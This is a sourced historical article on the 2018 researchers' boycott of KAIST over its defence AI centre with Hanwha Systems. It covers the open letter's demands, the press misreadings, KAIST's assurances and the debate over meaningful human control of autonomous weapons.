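# The 2018 Researchers' Boycott of KAIST over Autonomous Weapons

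## The research centre at KAIST and the reports that caused alarm

In April 2018 more than 50 researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, from 30 countries and territories, declared a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university. They objected to a defence research centre that KAIST had opened with an arms company, Hanwha Systems, and demanded assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. KAIST's president gave that assurance within days, and the researchers called off the boycott on 9 April.

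Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, organised the boycott. KAIST, formerly the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, is a state-run research university in Daejeon. It had 60 professors working on AI at the time, according to the background note to Walsh and colleagues' *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). Hanwha Systems is the defence electronics company of Hanwha Group, one of South Korea's largest conglomerates. Its products ranged from command and communication systems to guided weapons and electronic warfare, according to the company website cited in Park's Korea Times article, *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*.

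### Autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Newspapers usually call it a "killer robot". AI researchers who campaigned for a ban in 2015 gave the example of an armed quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) that searches for and kills people who meet preset criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people make all the targeting decisions for those. Their definition opens the letter that the company EDGE3 Technologies reprinted in *EDGE3 Signs Open Letter from AI and Robotics Researchers* (2015).

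Campaigners judge such weapons by the standard of meaningful human control, which requires people to keep real control over selecting and attacking targets. The term has no agreed definition. According to the civil society newsletter CCW Report (2017), dozens of states had endorsed "meaningful or appropriate or adequate" human control by November 2017, and those three adjectives could permit quite different weapons. In April 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty banning autonomous weapons, was still asking states to propose text spelling out the principles. Any promise KAIST made in these terms would leave room for interpretation.

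Walsh had been working for a ban for some years. He and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, announced the 2015 letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires (Tegmark, 2015, *Open letter on AI weapons*). The Future of Life Institute (2015), a non-profit that helped organise the letter, later counted 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. In August 2017 more than a hundred founders of AI and robotics companies sent the United Nations a similar appeal.

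Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A formal group of governmental experts first met on 13–17 November 2017, according to *Report on Activities* by the Campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2018), and was to meet again in Geneva on 9 April 2018. The CCW works by consensus, so a minority of states can hold up a ban that most would accept. Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will complained of this after the November meeting, as quoted in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018). On the eve of the April session, 22 states were calling for a ban. Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti joined them during the week, although China wanted to prohibit only the use of the weapons. South Korea is not among the resulting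 26 states listed in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2018).

### The centre and its four projects

KAIST and Hanwha Systems opened the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence on 20 February 2018. KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, and Hanwha Systems' chief executive, Chang Si-kweon, attended the opening. Twenty-five KAIST researchers were to take part, and Hanwha Systems would send its own staff as the research subjects required. The centre's schedule suited software better than a new weapon. A Hanwha public relations official told the Korea Times that the partners meant to complete four developments by the end of the year, ten months away.

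The fullest wording of the four projects comes from KAIST's own announcement, which New Atlas' *South Korea establishes research center to develop autonomous weapons* quotes:

- "AI-based command and decision systems". Software of this kind helps commanders to interpret a situation and choose a response. It could plan supply routes, and it could also propose targets. KAIST did not specify.
- "Composite navigation algorithms for mega-scale unmanned undersea vehicles", which means a way for large submarines without a crew to work out where they are.
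- "AI-based smart aircraft training systems". This is the project furthest from an autonomous weapon.
- "AI-based smart object tracking and recognition technology". A weapon that selects its own targets has to recognise and follow them first, so this project comes closest to what the researchers feared. A surveillance system needs the same technology, however, and may have no weapon attached.

The submarine drew particular attention, and a later paper gives some idea of what the navigation work may have involved. Researchers at KAIST and Hanwha Systems wrote *Geophysical Navigation for UUV without External Telemetry Systems* (Jang, Cho et al., 2020) with funding from Hanwha Systems. They did not name the centre, so its connection to the paper is inferred from the matching partners and subject. GPS signals do not penetrate water, and a submarine that estimates its position from its own motion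 accumulates error as it travels. The team corrected for this error by comparing measurements of the seabed, the magnetic field and gravity with maps of the area. In simulations, the typical position error fell from about 88 metres to about 17 at the surface and just under 20 at a depth of 400 metres.

Jang and colleagues had military uses in mind. They mentioned mine and anti-submarine warfare, and noted that magnetic and gravity sensors, unlike sonar, do not easily reveal a submarine to an enemy. But their algorithm estimates a position and does not choose targets. This kind of navigation could guide an armed submarine to a combat area while a person still made every decision to fire.

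Only the projects on command and decision systems and on object tracking and recognition could directly affect who or what selects a target. Neither partner had published the details that would determine whether they did.

### What the Korea Times reported

The researchers learned of the centre from Jun's February 2018 Korea Times article, *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*. The South China Morning Post reprinted it as *Project launched at Korean institute to develop AI weapons*, the headline Russell cited when he recalled how Walsh heard of the project.

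Jun began by reporting that the two partners were launching a project to develop AI for military weapons, "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Walsh's open letter later quoted these words as the centre's reported goal, though Jun had not attributed them to anyone. In April, Park wrote in the same newspaper that the partners themselves had announced they were entering this competition, in a press release at the opening. If that is right, the most alarming phrase in the affair came from the partners. But the parts of KAIST's announcement that others quoted are much milder, and Park may simply have been following Jun. KAIST removed its notice of the opening from its website, and Park could not establish why.

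A few paragraphs later, Jun turned to AI arms in general, which "would search for and eliminate targets without human control" and which people call the third revolution in warfare after gunpowder and nuclear weapons. Jun's examples were a missile that adjusts its own speed and altitude and detects enemy radar in flight, unmanned submarines with AI, and armed quadcopters. This passage does not describe the centre, whose four projects Jun listed afterwards in a separate paragraph, citing the Hanwha official. The two lists are easy to confuse because both include an unmanned submarine, but the centre's projects include neither a missile nor a quadcopter.

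The general passage also resembles the 2015 letter, which described quadcopters that "search for and eliminate people" and a third revolution in warfare. Jun discussed that letter at some length later in the article. Jun probably borrowed the description from the researchers' own warning, and three years later some of them probably read it as news about a laboratory in Daejeon.

Many readers took it that way. The researchers' press release ending the boycott, reproduced by Conn, ran the two passages together, so that KAIST appeared to have entered the arms competition by developing weapons that kill without human control. Hsu, in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, listed the missile and the quadcopters among the things the joint project might produce, and Meyer (2018), in *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*, likewise mistook Jun's general examples for the centre's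 aims. Walsh told Times Higher Education, in *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), that he had been advised of "four autonomous weapons projects" at the centre, including a submarine. The number and the submarine match the published list, but the projects on it are software and training systems rather than weapons.

Still, the article gave careful readers reason to be concerned and to ask KAIST what it was doing. It makes clear that the work was military and that Hanwha Systems hoped to sell the results. Chang spoke of providing "innovative AI technologies to our customers", and according to Park he also talked at the opening of combining AI with existing "weapons systems". Jun described American policy, under which only a human may press the button to attack, but reported no comparable commitment from KAIST, Hanwha Systems or the South Korean government.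 Jun also quoted no one from KAIST. The article is therefore good evidence that a university had agreed to develop AI for an arms company's products, but weak evidence that anyone there intended to build a weapon that picks its own targets.

### The charges against Hanwha

The researchers also objected to KAIST's choice of partner, Hanwha Systems. Walsh told Times Higher Education that the company posed "serious warning signs". According to the closing press release, it built both cluster munitions and "a fully autonomous weapon, the SGR-A1 Sentry Robot", and Norway had excluded Hanwha from its national fund on ethical grounds in 2008.

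Cluster munitions are bombs or shells that scatter many smaller explosives over a wide area. An international convention prohibits them, but South Korea has not joined it. According to Park's report, a Hanwha Systems spokesman replied to Walsh that the manufacturer of the munitions was a different company, Hanwha Corporation, which is a holding company of the group.

The Norwegian documents support the spokesman's account. The Council on Ethics, which advises Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, recommended on 15 May 2007 that the fund drop Hanwha Corporation. The company had confirmed by letter that it produced cluster munitions for delivery from the air and the ground, and the fund's guidelines exclude makers of weapons whose normal use may violate fundamental humanitarian principles. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *One producer of cluster munitions and two producers of nuclear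 weapons excluded* (2008) made the decision public on 11 January 2008, after the fund had sold its shares. The decision cannot have been aimed at Hanwha Systems, which was then called Samsung Thales and did not yet belong to the group. Hanwha (2015) announced its acquisition of that company seven years later. It later bought the half that the French firm Thales still owned and gave the company its present name.

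The exclusion was still in force during the boycott. It ended in 2021, after Hanwha Corporation told the Council that a separate company, KDI, had taken over the production of cluster munitions and that Hanwha had sold all its interests in KDI at the end of 2020. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Hanwha Corp* (2021) relies on that statement, and Norges Bank, the fund's manager, followed the recommendation in its *Decisions on exclusion and revoking of exclusion*.

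Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed the SGR-A1 sentry gun to help guard the border with North Korea, and had prototypes by 2006. Hanwha acquired Samsung Techwin in the same 2015 deal as Samsung Thales, but the two remained separately managed subsidiaries. VICE nevertheless reported that Hanwha Systems "already deploys autonomous weapons on the North Korean border". Sources disagree on whether the gun is autonomous. Researchers at California Polytechnic State University concluded in 2008 that it could fire in a fully automatic mode, but a Samsung Techwin spokesman denied in 2010 that it could fire automatically at what it detects. New Atlas also cited reports that the border robots need human approval to shoot.

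The charges were therefore wrong about Hanwha Systems. For Hanwha Group as a whole, the charge about cluster munitions was right, and the one about the SGR-A1 was right about the maker but arguable about the weapon. The distinction may not have helped KAIST much, because the companies belonged to one group, which planned to develop their defence businesses together, and Chang had been a senior manager in Hanwha Corporation's defence division before he took over Hanwha Systems.

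KAIST also had a more direct link to a maker of cluster munitions, which the open letter did not mention. According to a chronology that KAIST published, it signed an agreement in November 2017 for a research centre with the defence research institute of Poongsan, another South Korean arms company. Norway had excluded Poongsan Corporation more than a year before Hanwha, as the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *South Korean producer of cluster munitions excluded from the Government Pension Fund* (2006) records. The chronology also shows that KAIST signed an agreement for another defence centre, with the arms company LIG Nex1, on 20 February 2018, the day the Hanwha centre opened. The Hanwha project was one of several, and it seems to have attracted the protest because of how an English-language newspaper had described it.

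### The inquiries of March 2018

In the dated record, Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign from Human Rights Watch, was the first to put questions in writing. On 5 March 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) sent her letter to South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, with copies to Shin and the country's ambassador to the UN in Geneva. Wareham quoted KAIST's announcement, singled out command and decision systems and object tracking from the four projects, and asked for clarification about "the weaponization of these systems" and about reports that the centre intended to develop fully autonomous weapons.

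Wareham also cited the government's own record at the CCW talks. South Korea had taken part from the beginning and had chaired a session in 2015. That year its delegation had said it was wary of weapons that remove meaningful human control, because they might malfunction, leave nobody accountable and raise ethical concerns. A KAIST representative had given a presentation at the 2016 meeting. Wareham asked the government to discuss the centre at the April session and to explain how people would keep control over identifying, selecting and engaging targets and over individual attacks. She also suggested national legislation.

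Walsh wrote to Shin separately. Russell told Hsu that Walsh and the Campaign had both written to KAIST's president and that, as far as he knew, neither had received a reply. The Campaign had actually addressed its letter to the minister and copied Shin in, so only Walsh had put the question to KAIST directly. Russell also asked Steve Kang, a former president of KAIST, about the contract. Kang apparently knew nothing about it, because KAIST had concluded it after he left office.

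Two weeks was a short time for a university to answer questions about a defence contract, but the Geneva session was approaching. According to Russell, Walsh proposed a boycott after the two weeks had passed and began asking other researchers to sign.

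## What the letter demanded, what it threatened and who signed it

Walsh dated the letter March 2018 and posted it on his page at the University of New South Wales, with the list of signatories and a background note underneath. It reached the press on 4 April. The text has three paragraphs: a complaint, a conditional threat, and an argument that ends in an appeal to KAIST.

### The complaint and the condition

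The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* began with the signatories' concern that KAIST had opened a defence centre with "South Korea's leading arms company". They relied on the Korea Times for the centre's purpose, quoting its phrase about the global competition to develop autonomous arms after the words "It has been reported", which fairly described what they knew. In the next sentence they dropped this caution and called it "regrettable" that KAIST "looks to accelerate the arms race", as if the university had announced this aim itself.

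The boycott would last until KAIST's president gave assurances, "which we have sought but not received", that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Shin could meet this demand with a one-sentence promise, without closing the centre, ending the contract with Hanwha Systems, publishing details of the four projects or letting anyone inspect them. The demand also covered only this centre, so a promise in exactly these terms would have left KAIST free to do the same work elsewhere, for instance in the centres it had agreed to set up with Poongsan and LIG Nex1.

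The signatories also did not say whether a university "develops" an autonomous weapon when it writes a tracking algorithm that an arms company later builds into one. This mattered because KAIST's share of the work was mostly software.

The letter closes by urging KAIST to work on uses of AI that "improve and not harm human lives". Taken literally, that would rule out much ordinary military research, but the signatories did not make it a condition for ending the boycott.

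### The threat and its leverage

The threatened sanction was much broader than the demand. The signatories would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST". For example, they would not visit the university, host its people or take part in research projects that included it. The refusal to join projects was the broadest of these measures, because it would apply even to a project led from another country if a KAIST group was involved. The boycott's terms covered AI professors who had nothing to do with the centre and even the university's chemists, although AI and robotics researchers could in practice withhold little from a chemist.

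Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought it "a bit extreme" to shun a whole university for the work of one laboratory. Crowder (2018), who reported the remark in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, conceded that Arkin might have a point, but expected little from the UN talks and thought that perhaps only extreme actions could slow the weapons' development. Threatening the whole university also had a practical rationale. The centre had an industrial partner and could probably have managed without foreign guests, whereas Shin, the one who could give the assurance, was responsible for all of KAIST.

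The signatories had no authority over KAIST and did not fund it, so they could only withhold their cooperation. But a research university relies heavily on foreign colleagues, who write joint papers and grant applications with its staff, take in its doctoral students and invite its professors to speak. KAIST also had a high reputation to protect. Walsh called it "the MIT of Korea", according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018), and his background note put it 46th in the QS world rankings. Fortune (2018) wrote that the boycott could have "a real impact" because the signatories came from so many universities.

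Belfield (2020) argued in *Activism by the AI Community* that AI researchers had unusual bargaining power at the time because employers wanted far more specialists than they could find. The paper uses a definition from labour economics, in which bargaining power is the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. The theory is about employees, such as the 3,000 Google staff who protested against a Pentagon contract in the same month. The signatories did not work for KAIST, but the same comparison applies. Each signatory gave up one possible partner among hundreds, while KAIST stood to lose all the signatories, including several heads of institutes. The number of joint projects at stake is unknown. The signatories committed only themselves to the boycott, and a notice on Walsh's page stated that the letter did not represent his university's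 position.

The earlier open letters had no such leverage. They asked governments for a treaty, and a government could ignore them without consequence. Even a willing government could not deliver a ban alone, because the CCW works by consensus. Shin could give his assurance alone, within a day. Because the threat was conditional, he also knew what would end it, whereas a plain condemnation would have given him little reason to answer. Publicity also mattered, since KAIST had apparently not replied to Walsh's private letter but could hardly ignore newspapers around the world. Hsu thought the boycott was novel because it targeted a specific university and used expertise as "a bargaining tool".

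According to Conn, Walsh also hoped the boycott would "add urgency to the discussions at the UN", which governments were to resume the following Monday, and said it showed that the AI and robotics community did not support autonomous weapons.

### The argument against the weapons

The signatories' first claim was that KAIST would speed up an arms race. Walsh said in the press release that the race had already begun and that the United States, China, Russia and Britain were among the countries developing prototypes. If so, one more centre with a few dozen researchers would have added little directly, but it could have added more through its effect on rivals, since people tend to accept these weapons when they believe an opponent is building them. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons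 and 39% supported it, but opinion changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was working on them. According to *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes in nine countries, earlier research also showed that individual opposition to lethal autonomy is "heterogeneous and conditional".

This mechanism supports the signatories' worry about announcements like the one in the Korea Times. But it also raises a problem for their remedy, because the pressure on South Korea would remain if KAIST held back and other countries did not.

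Next they predicted that autonomous weapons would let people fight wars faster and on a larger scale than ever before. Few people dispute the speed. Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because the weapons react faster than people, and opponents fear that fighting could then escalate before anyone has time to intervene. On scale, Russell has argued that a small group can launch a very large number of weapons if none needs its own supervisor. But someone still has to build and pay for the weapons, and they have to work. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists both unanticipated escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of weapons that use AI for targeting. Unreliable weapons could still kill a great many people, so doubts about reliability weaken the claim about military power more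 than the claim about danger.

The signatories also warned that despots and terrorists could turn the weapons on innocent people, "removing any ethical restraints". The warning is most convincing for despots. A ruler who wants to massacre civilians needs soldiers who will obey, and Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, points out that with machines he would not have to fear mutiny. Terrorists already have willing killers, so they would gain reach and numbers rather than obedience. Walsh accepted that programmers might be able to make a weapon behave ethically, but he told Times Higher Education that "there's no program that can't be hacked" and that North Korea would remove any safeguards. None of this explains how work at KAIST would reach such people. The route is easy to imagine for cheap armed drones but much harder to imagine for large submarines'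 navigation software.

### Whether the ban on blinding lasers is a precedent

The signatories ended with the example of blinding lasers, which states had banned. In the same way, they wrote, "we can simply decide not to develop" autonomous weapons. States adopted the laser ban in October 1995 as a protocol to the CCW, and it has worked. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) reports that no state has ever used permanently blinding lasers in war.

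But the decision to ban blinding lasers was not a simple one, and it took about twenty years. Stop Killer Robots (2014) recounts that discussions began in the mid-1970s, when Sweden raised the matter at Red Cross meetings. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it does not forbid developing them, and China and the United States were both developing lasers to injure eyesight in 1995. Governments therefore gave up a weapon that was nearly ready, which is little guide to whether researchers should refuse to begin work on one.

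A bigger difficulty is that much of the software in an autonomous weapon also has civilian uses. Human Rights Watch replied that the same was true of lasers. The protocol let governments keep the lasers they wanted for guiding weapons and measuring distances, and it did not hold up laser eye surgery. A ban on autonomous weapons could likewise apply only to research that has no other use or is explicitly intended for such a weapon.

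Crootof, a law professor, thought the comparison failed for other reasons. She set out twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed and found that only one, pressure from civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies had lost little by giving up blinding lasers, because lasers that dazzle temporarily often do the same job. Autonomous weapons can do things no human soldier can, such as react at superhuman speed. With lasers, states also knew exactly what they were renouncing, but they had not agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and violations would be hard to detect.

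Human Rights Watch seems right that civilian uses alone need not prevent a ban, but Crootof's point about detection is more serious for a university. The same tracking software could run in a surveillance camera, a gun that waits for an operator's order or a gun that fires by itself. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* proposes defining the weapons by their behaviour, which could help inspectors judge a finished system but would help less with a laboratory algorithm that is not yet part of any weapon. At that stage outsiders can judge the work by little except what the researchers say they intend, which is what the signatories asked Shin to state.

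Governments have moved slowly on autonomous weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that governments have been discussing these weapons for more than a decade.

### The signatories and their reasons

Walsh's list has 57 people from 30 countries and territories, all listed as professors. The closing statement gives the number as 56, so Walsh may have left himself out or miscounted. He seems to have compiled the list in a hurry, since it misspells his own university, UNSW, as "USNW".

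Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind most recent advances in AI, both signed. Their names gave the letter much of its weight. Other prominent machine learning researchers who signed were Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge. The roboticists Wolfram Burgard of Freiburg and Bruno Siciliano of Naples also signed, as did Benjamin Wah, provost of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and Noel Sharkey of Sheffield, already a well-known campaigner against autonomous weapons.

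Thirty-seven of the 57 signatories worked in Europe and only four in the United States. Five were in East Asia: two in Hong Kong and one each in mainland China, Japan and Taiwan. Nobody at a South Korean institution signed. Researchers there were best placed to find out what KAIST was doing, but they would also have risked the most by signing.

Bengio told Hsu that machines "now and in the foreseeable future" had no understanding of moral values or of psychological and social questions. He said a human should therefore play a significant part in any decision that affects people's lives, well-being or dignity, including decisions to keep someone in jail as well as decisions to kill. He cautiously described the affair as a major university making a deal for "potentially" developing killer robots. Bengio's reasoning depends on what machines can understand, whereas Walsh objected in principle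 to letting a machine decide who lives or dies, which he called "an ethical red line".

Russell normally had "misgivings" about boycotts. He thought this one was appropriate because AI researchers already broadly and publicly opposed the weapons, so the signatories were holding KAIST to a standard the field had accepted. He compared the boycott to doctors' strict policy against taking part in executions, and rejected the idea that scientists should leave politics to politicians.

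### Whether they spoke for their field

Russell's reason holds only if that broad agreement exists. The signatories cannot prove that it does, because Walsh chose whom to ask. The 2015 letter cannot prove it either, because only people who agreed with it signed.

A survey published in 2021 provides better evidence. Of 524 researchers who had published at the top AI and machine learning conferences, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed them working on military logistics. The respondents thus made much the same distinction as the letter. But they were not judging a boycott, and two of KAIST's projects, on command and decision systems and on object tracking, fall between logistics and lethal autonomous weapons. The figures are also old, and predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

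Researchers' views of military work in general were milder. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals in 2020 about projects funded by the US Department of Defense. About 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Belfield noted doubts about whether the field was united on military AI, and thought those who favoured working with armed forces might prove more cohesive than those who opposed it.

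*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a newer and much larger survey, which 4,260 researchers answered in June and July 2024. Respondents were much less keen on government funding for military AI than for healthcare or education. Two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects in the world, which is close to Russell's view of his profession. The survey does not settle whether the signatories spoke for their field, because the paper reports no question about autonomous weapons and fewer than one in twelve of the people invited completed the survey. The signatories probably did speak for most of their field on the weapons themselves, but there is no good evidence on whether most of their colleagues would have boycotted KAIST over a newspaper report.

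### Why KAIST and not other universities

KAIST was far from the only university doing military AI research. The Dutch peace organisation PAX, a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published a survey of such work two years later. In it, Beck, Beenes and Kayser (2020), in *Conflicted intelligence*, described several projects that look at least as worrying as KAIST's:

- Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh spent $172 million of direct funding from the US Department of Defense in the year to June 2017. It worked on a programme for offensive swarms, and from 2019 it hosted a US Army task force on AI, which sought algorithms to identify targets in drone footage.
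- Imperial College London had developed flight control algorithms for the Demon, a drone with some autonomy.
- Tsinghua University in Beijing received about 100 million yuan for research that included cooperation between humans and machines in combat.
- The University of New South Wales, Walsh's own university, joined the University of Queensland in 2019 in a five-year project on making autonomous weapons behave ethically, through its Canberra campus. The Australian Defence Department paid A$9 million for it.

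Some of this came after the boycott, so the signatories could not have objected to it in March 2018. But Carnegie Mellon had worked with the Pentagon for more than 70 years, and no comparable group of researchers had threatened to boycott it. Beck and colleagues also give the University of Cambridge, where Ghahramani worked, as an example of a British university that cooperates with the defence ministry or arms producers. Boycotting KAIST was probably also easier for the signatories than boycotting a large American university with which many of them had ties.

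The signatories appear to have objected to a particular reported aim rather than to military research in general. Walsh said that robots were perfect for clearing minefields, where no person should have to risk life or limb. He told the Guardian that AI could save lives "including in a military context", as quoted in CGTN's *AI experts call for boycotting S. Korea university on developing ‘killer robots’*. He was alarmed that KAIST would "openly declare" autonomous weapons as its goal and choose such a partner. Beck and colleagues made a similar distinction. They counted navigation among the less controversial military uses of new technology, which would cover one of the centre's four projects, but listed software for tracking targets among the technologies relevant to autonomous weapons.

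This reply justifies treating KAIST differently only if KAIST had declared that goal, and the evidence that it had was weak. The Australian project fits Walsh's description better, because its lead researcher said openly that it aimed to convince people "that autonomous weapons are a force for good". Beck and colleagues reported that AI experts had criticised the idea behind the project, but did not mention a boycott.

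The charge of inconsistency fits some signatories less well than others. Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, who signed the letter, later co-wrote *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), which examines the Pentagon's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023, concentrating on those addressed to AI researchers. The paper describes the funding as a way of enlisting academics in developing algorithmic warfare.

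## KAIST's reply, the end of the boycott and the press coverage

Shin had left Walsh's private letter unanswered for a month, but he replied on the day the open letter came out. In his assurance, he repeated the signatories' key phrase word for word and kept the contract with Hanwha Systems and all four projects.

### From the letter to the end of the boycott

Walsh had scheduled the letter for release on Wednesday 4 April 2018. Times Higher Education apparently knew of it beforehand and asked KAIST for a response. KAIST "vehemently denied" any intention to work on autonomous weapons. The magazine's first report therefore included the signatories' complaint that they had received no assurances and Shin's statement giving such an assurance. Walsh told the magazine that the reply left "some questions unanswered" and that he would consult the other signatories.

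Reuters could not get a comment from KAIST or Hanwha Systems outside office hours. Its first story, which Gulf Times ran as *Researchers to boycott South Korean university*, took Shin's words from Times Higher Education. A later version, in the Taipei Times, reported that KAIST had responded "within hours". Walsh now called the quick response a success, but he still had to speak to everyone who had signed.

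On Thursday 5 April, Shin issued a fuller public statement, and KAIST emailed its position to the signatories. KAIST told Sohn (2018, *Korea's KAIST rebuts global boycott*) that some of them wrote back to thank the university for clarifying the matter. Walsh also replied, but a KAIST spokesman told Park that Walsh had not yet confirmed whether he would stop the boycott. Meyer reported that Walsh told CNN he had "a few question marks about what they intend to do" but that KAIST had broadly responded appropriately.

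Noel Sharkey, one of the first to sign, also welcomed Shin's letter, but said in the BBC's *South Korean university boycotted over 'killer robots'* that the signatories needed "a little time to discuss the relationship between Kaist and Hanwha". The signatories had not made that relationship a condition in their open letter.

On Monday 9 April, Walsh and KAIST both announced that the signatories had ended the boycott. The UN talks on autonomous weapons resumed in Geneva the same day. Walsh had hoped that KAIST would lobby the South Korean government to call for meaningful human control at the talks, according to HotHardware's *South Korean University Denies Development Of Killer Robots*. Crowder (2018) reported the end of the boycott in an article dated 6 April, but also placed the open letter in the previous week, so the date is probably wrong or the text is a later update.

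### Whether anyone cut off contact

Reporters disagreed about whether a boycott had taken place. The BBC wrote that experts "have boycotted" KAIST and would refuse to work with it until they lifted the boycott. Times Higher Education wrote of a "threatened boycott" and said the researchers would "maintain academic contacts". Hsu called the boycott "proposed". Meyer used "threaten" in the headline and "announced" in the first sentence.

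The wording of the letter supports the BBC's account. The signatories said they would boycott KAIST until its president gave assurances, and they set no later starting date. In the closing statement they promised to "once again visit and host researchers from KAIST", which suggests they had stopped. But none of these reports names a cancelled visit, a guest turned away or a project that lost a partner. Reuters wrote on the first day that it was unclear how many exchanges the boycott would derail, and the boycott lasted only five days, including a weekend. It was probably formally in force from 4 to 9 April without the signatories having to refuse anything.

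### What Shin promised

Shin's statements differ in strength:

- KAIST had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". This covers the whole university, but it describes a present intention rather than a commitment.
- The centre "does not intend to develop any lethal autonomous weapon systems", and its research activities "do not target individual attacks". This again describes an intention.
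- KAIST "will not conduct any research activities counter to human dignity", among which Shin counted "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Only here did he make a promise about the future.

Shin's phrase about individual attacks is unclear. It may come from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' (2018) letter of 5 March, which asked how people would keep control "over individual attacks" and of which Shin had received a copy. If he was responding to that question, his statement that the research was not aimed at attacks did not answer it.

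Shin went further than the signatories had demanded by speaking for the whole university, not just the centre, and by ruling out research as well as development. His promise would therefore also cover the centres that KAIST had agreed to set up with Poongsan and LIG Nex1. But it fell short of their demand in another way, because his firm promise binds only KAIST, and the centre's staff would include people from Hanwha Systems. The company could take an algorithm from the centre and build it into a weapon without KAIST breaking its word.

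Shin also adopted the term "meaningful human control" without defining it. New Atlas noted that the provisional agenda in Geneva suggested governments still had to work out what the term meant, and Gizmodo asked what it could mean for a university working on uncrewed undersea vehicles. Shin did not offer inspections or reports on the work, but the signatories had not asked for either.

Walsh described the assurance as broader than its wording supports. He told Reuters that KAIST had made "two significant concessions" by agreeing not to develop autonomous weapons and to "ensure meaningful human control". When the boycott ended, according to New Atlas, he said that KAIST would ensure such control over "any AI-based weapon that will be developed". Shin had promised only to avoid research on weapons without such control, not to ensure that other developers' weapons had it.

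Russell was more sober, telling Hsu, "Short of repudiating the contract itself, this was the best we could hope for." He added that many signatories wanted to watch KAIST's work to see whether the declaration "has meaning". Bengio was satisfied for now.

Russell's judgement is fair if one measures the assurance against the letter, but KAIST could have gone beyond a bare promise without ending the contract. It could have published the purpose of its tracking software, or stated who would own the results and whether Hanwha Systems could use them in weapons. Such details would also have made the centre's work easier to monitor. Without them, outsiders had to rely on whatever the centre's researchers and Hanwha Systems chose to publish.

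### KAIST's defence of the centre

Shin said he was "saddened" by the boycott. He wrote that KAIST valued human rights and ethical standards "to a very high degree" and was aware that all new technologies, including AI, raise ethical concerns. The centre aimed to develop algorithms for "efficient logistical systems", unmanned navigation and aviation training. KAIST would educate the researchers and provide consultation.

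The university did not apologise for working with an arms company. It said on the Thursday that it would continue to cooperate with Hanwha Systems and conduct research on defence technologies, Park reported. This did not contradict its assurance, because the signatories had not asked it to give up military research.

Published sources support much of this defence. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had quoted KAIST's notice of the opening, which described the centre's goal as contributing to "research on national defense incorporating artificial intelligence". Hanwha's website described the partnership in similarly general terms. None of the four projects was a weapon.

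But Shin named only three aims, while the notice had listed four projects. Navigation and aviation training match two of the projects. "Logistical systems" may be a milder name for the command and decision systems, which could plan supplies as well as attacks. Shin may simply have been summarising, but he did not mention the object tracking and recognition project, which most needed explaining because it was the closest to a weapon that picks its own targets.

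KAIST weakened its case in other ways too. Its press release after the boycott described Hanwha Systems as an "IT firm", according to Park, although the company sold guided weapons. Park, New Atlas and Gizmodo all noticed that KAIST had also taken down its announcement of the centre's opening. Whatever the reason, KAIST had little to gain from this, because the announcement was the best evidence that the centre was not building missiles or quadcopters, and removing it made the university look as if it had something to hide.

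### The unmanned submarine

In a Reuters story printed by the Taipei Times, Walsh described one of his remaining doubts: it was unclear how anyone could keep meaningful human control of an uncrewed submarine that was underwater and unable to communicate. KAIST was working on navigation for such submarines. Navigation software is not a weapon, so whether the doubt is justified depends on what else the submarine carries and what orders it has.

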